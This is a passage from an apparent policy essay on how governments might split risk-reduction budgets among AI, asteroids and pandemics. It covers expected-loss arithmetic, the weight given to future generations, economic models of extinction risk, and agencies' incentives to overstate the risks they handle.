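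Telescope observations settled within weeks whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 was likely to hit Earth. No observation is likely to settle the size of the risk from AI so quickly, and a government that waits for certainty could still be waiting when the danger arrives. This is a reason to start with the programmes that are worth funding even on the low estimate, while researchers work on how large the risk is.

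### How much worse is extinction?

Estimates of harm are uncertain too, mainly because people disagree about how much future generations count. That disagreement doesn't affect the ratio between the budgets for two catastrophes that would both end humanity. A 2 percent risk of extinction has 200 times the expected loss of a 0.01 percent risk, whether extinction means losing 8.2 billion lives or 8.2 trillion.

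It matters a great deal when only one of the catastrophes would end humanity. The table compares a 0.01 percent risk of extinction with a 10 percent risk of a pandemic that kills a tenth of the world's people but does not harm later generations. Each future generation is assumed to be the size of today's population.

| Future generations counted | Expected loss from extinction | Expected loss from the pandemic | Extinction's budget under the proportional rule |
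|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 820,000 lives | 82 million lives | 1/100 of the pandemic's |
| 99 | 82 million | 82 million | the same |
| 9,999 | 8.2 billion | 82 million | 100 times the pandemic's |

A planner can't determine which row to use from a survey or experiment. The choice also affects the comparison between AI and asteroids, since many of the catastrophes in those estimates would leave survivors. On the superforecasters' estimate, AI has about 2,200 times the expected deaths of asteroids today. If one in ten of those AI catastrophes ended humanity, extinction from AI would be about 2,700 times as likely as extinction from an asteroid, using AI Impacts' figure of 1 in 100 million a year, so counting future generations would change the comparison little. If half of them ended humanity, the ratio would be 13,500, and a planner who cared mainly about the distant future would want a much larger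 share for AI.

Some economists doubt that extinction is even as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier points out that Jones has to assume it is, and that the small sums governments spend on asteroids may mean the public disagrees. The budgets are also consistent with another explanation she offers, that people care a great deal about extinction but can't judge small probabilities.

If people do value the long-run future, tiny risks can justify large sacrifices. In Growiec and Prettner's model (*The Economics of p(doom)*, 2025), a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk that looks almost negligible, especially if she is patient and expects AI to bring fast growth.

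The same two economists reached a nearly opposite conclusion about how people respond to danger in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). They argue that a risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to have a future to invest in. A benefit 50 years away counts for about 60 percent of its value if the chance of extinction is 1 percent each year, but only about 8 percent if the chance is 5 percent. They conclude that a greater threat gives people less incentive to invest in avoiding it.

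A permanent risk can weaken the proportional rule in a similar way. If humanity faces a constant 1 percent chance of extinction each year, it can expect to last 100 years, and cutting the risk by a tenth adds 11 years. If the risk is 0.1 percent, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years, and cutting the risk by a tenth adds 111. So the same percentage cut adds fewer years when the risk is higher. But if the danger is concentrated in one period, such as the arrival of advanced AI, and the future afterwards is fairly safe, cutting a larger risk by a tenth saves more.

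### Who gains from a high estimate?

If money follows estimated risk, every agency gains from a high estimate of the risk it handles. Insurers also have a reason to overestimate, but *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) notes that they can do so without losing money only until competitors estimate more accurately and charge less. Government agencies don't face this kind of competition.

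There is little direct evidence that agencies inflate their estimates. The EPA's 1987 rankings are evidence to the contrary, since its staff did not exaggerate the risk from hazardous waste. But they might have ranked the problems differently if their budgets had depended on the rankings.

For AI, the evidence consists mainly of accusations. Lashkari quotes the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who said that people committed to the cause of existential risk had funded, phrased and analysed the leading survey of AI researchers. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who thought many of its questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Neither criticism shows that the answers were too high. Lashkari adds that respondents may overstate small probabilities or react to dramatic examples, which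 could raise the estimates unintentionally. AI developers have an incentive to give low estimates if high ones would bring tighter regulation, but some may gain from publicity about how powerful their systems are.

Independent checks make exaggeration harder. NASA and ESA each calculated the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, and their estimates peaked at 3.1 and 2.8 percent. Both then cut their estimates to almost nothing within days, although a continuing threat might have helped their budgets. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) described the rise and fall as an expected pattern. Two teams can't check a forecast about AI in 2100 against the same observations, as they can with an asteroid's orbit.

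*Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* suggests asking experts how much each countermeasure would reduce a risk, rather than how large the risk is. This is closer to what the equal-marginal rule requires. Agencies would still have an incentive to exaggerate what their programmes achieve, but outsiders can check some of those claims within a few years, such as how many asteroids a new telescope has found.
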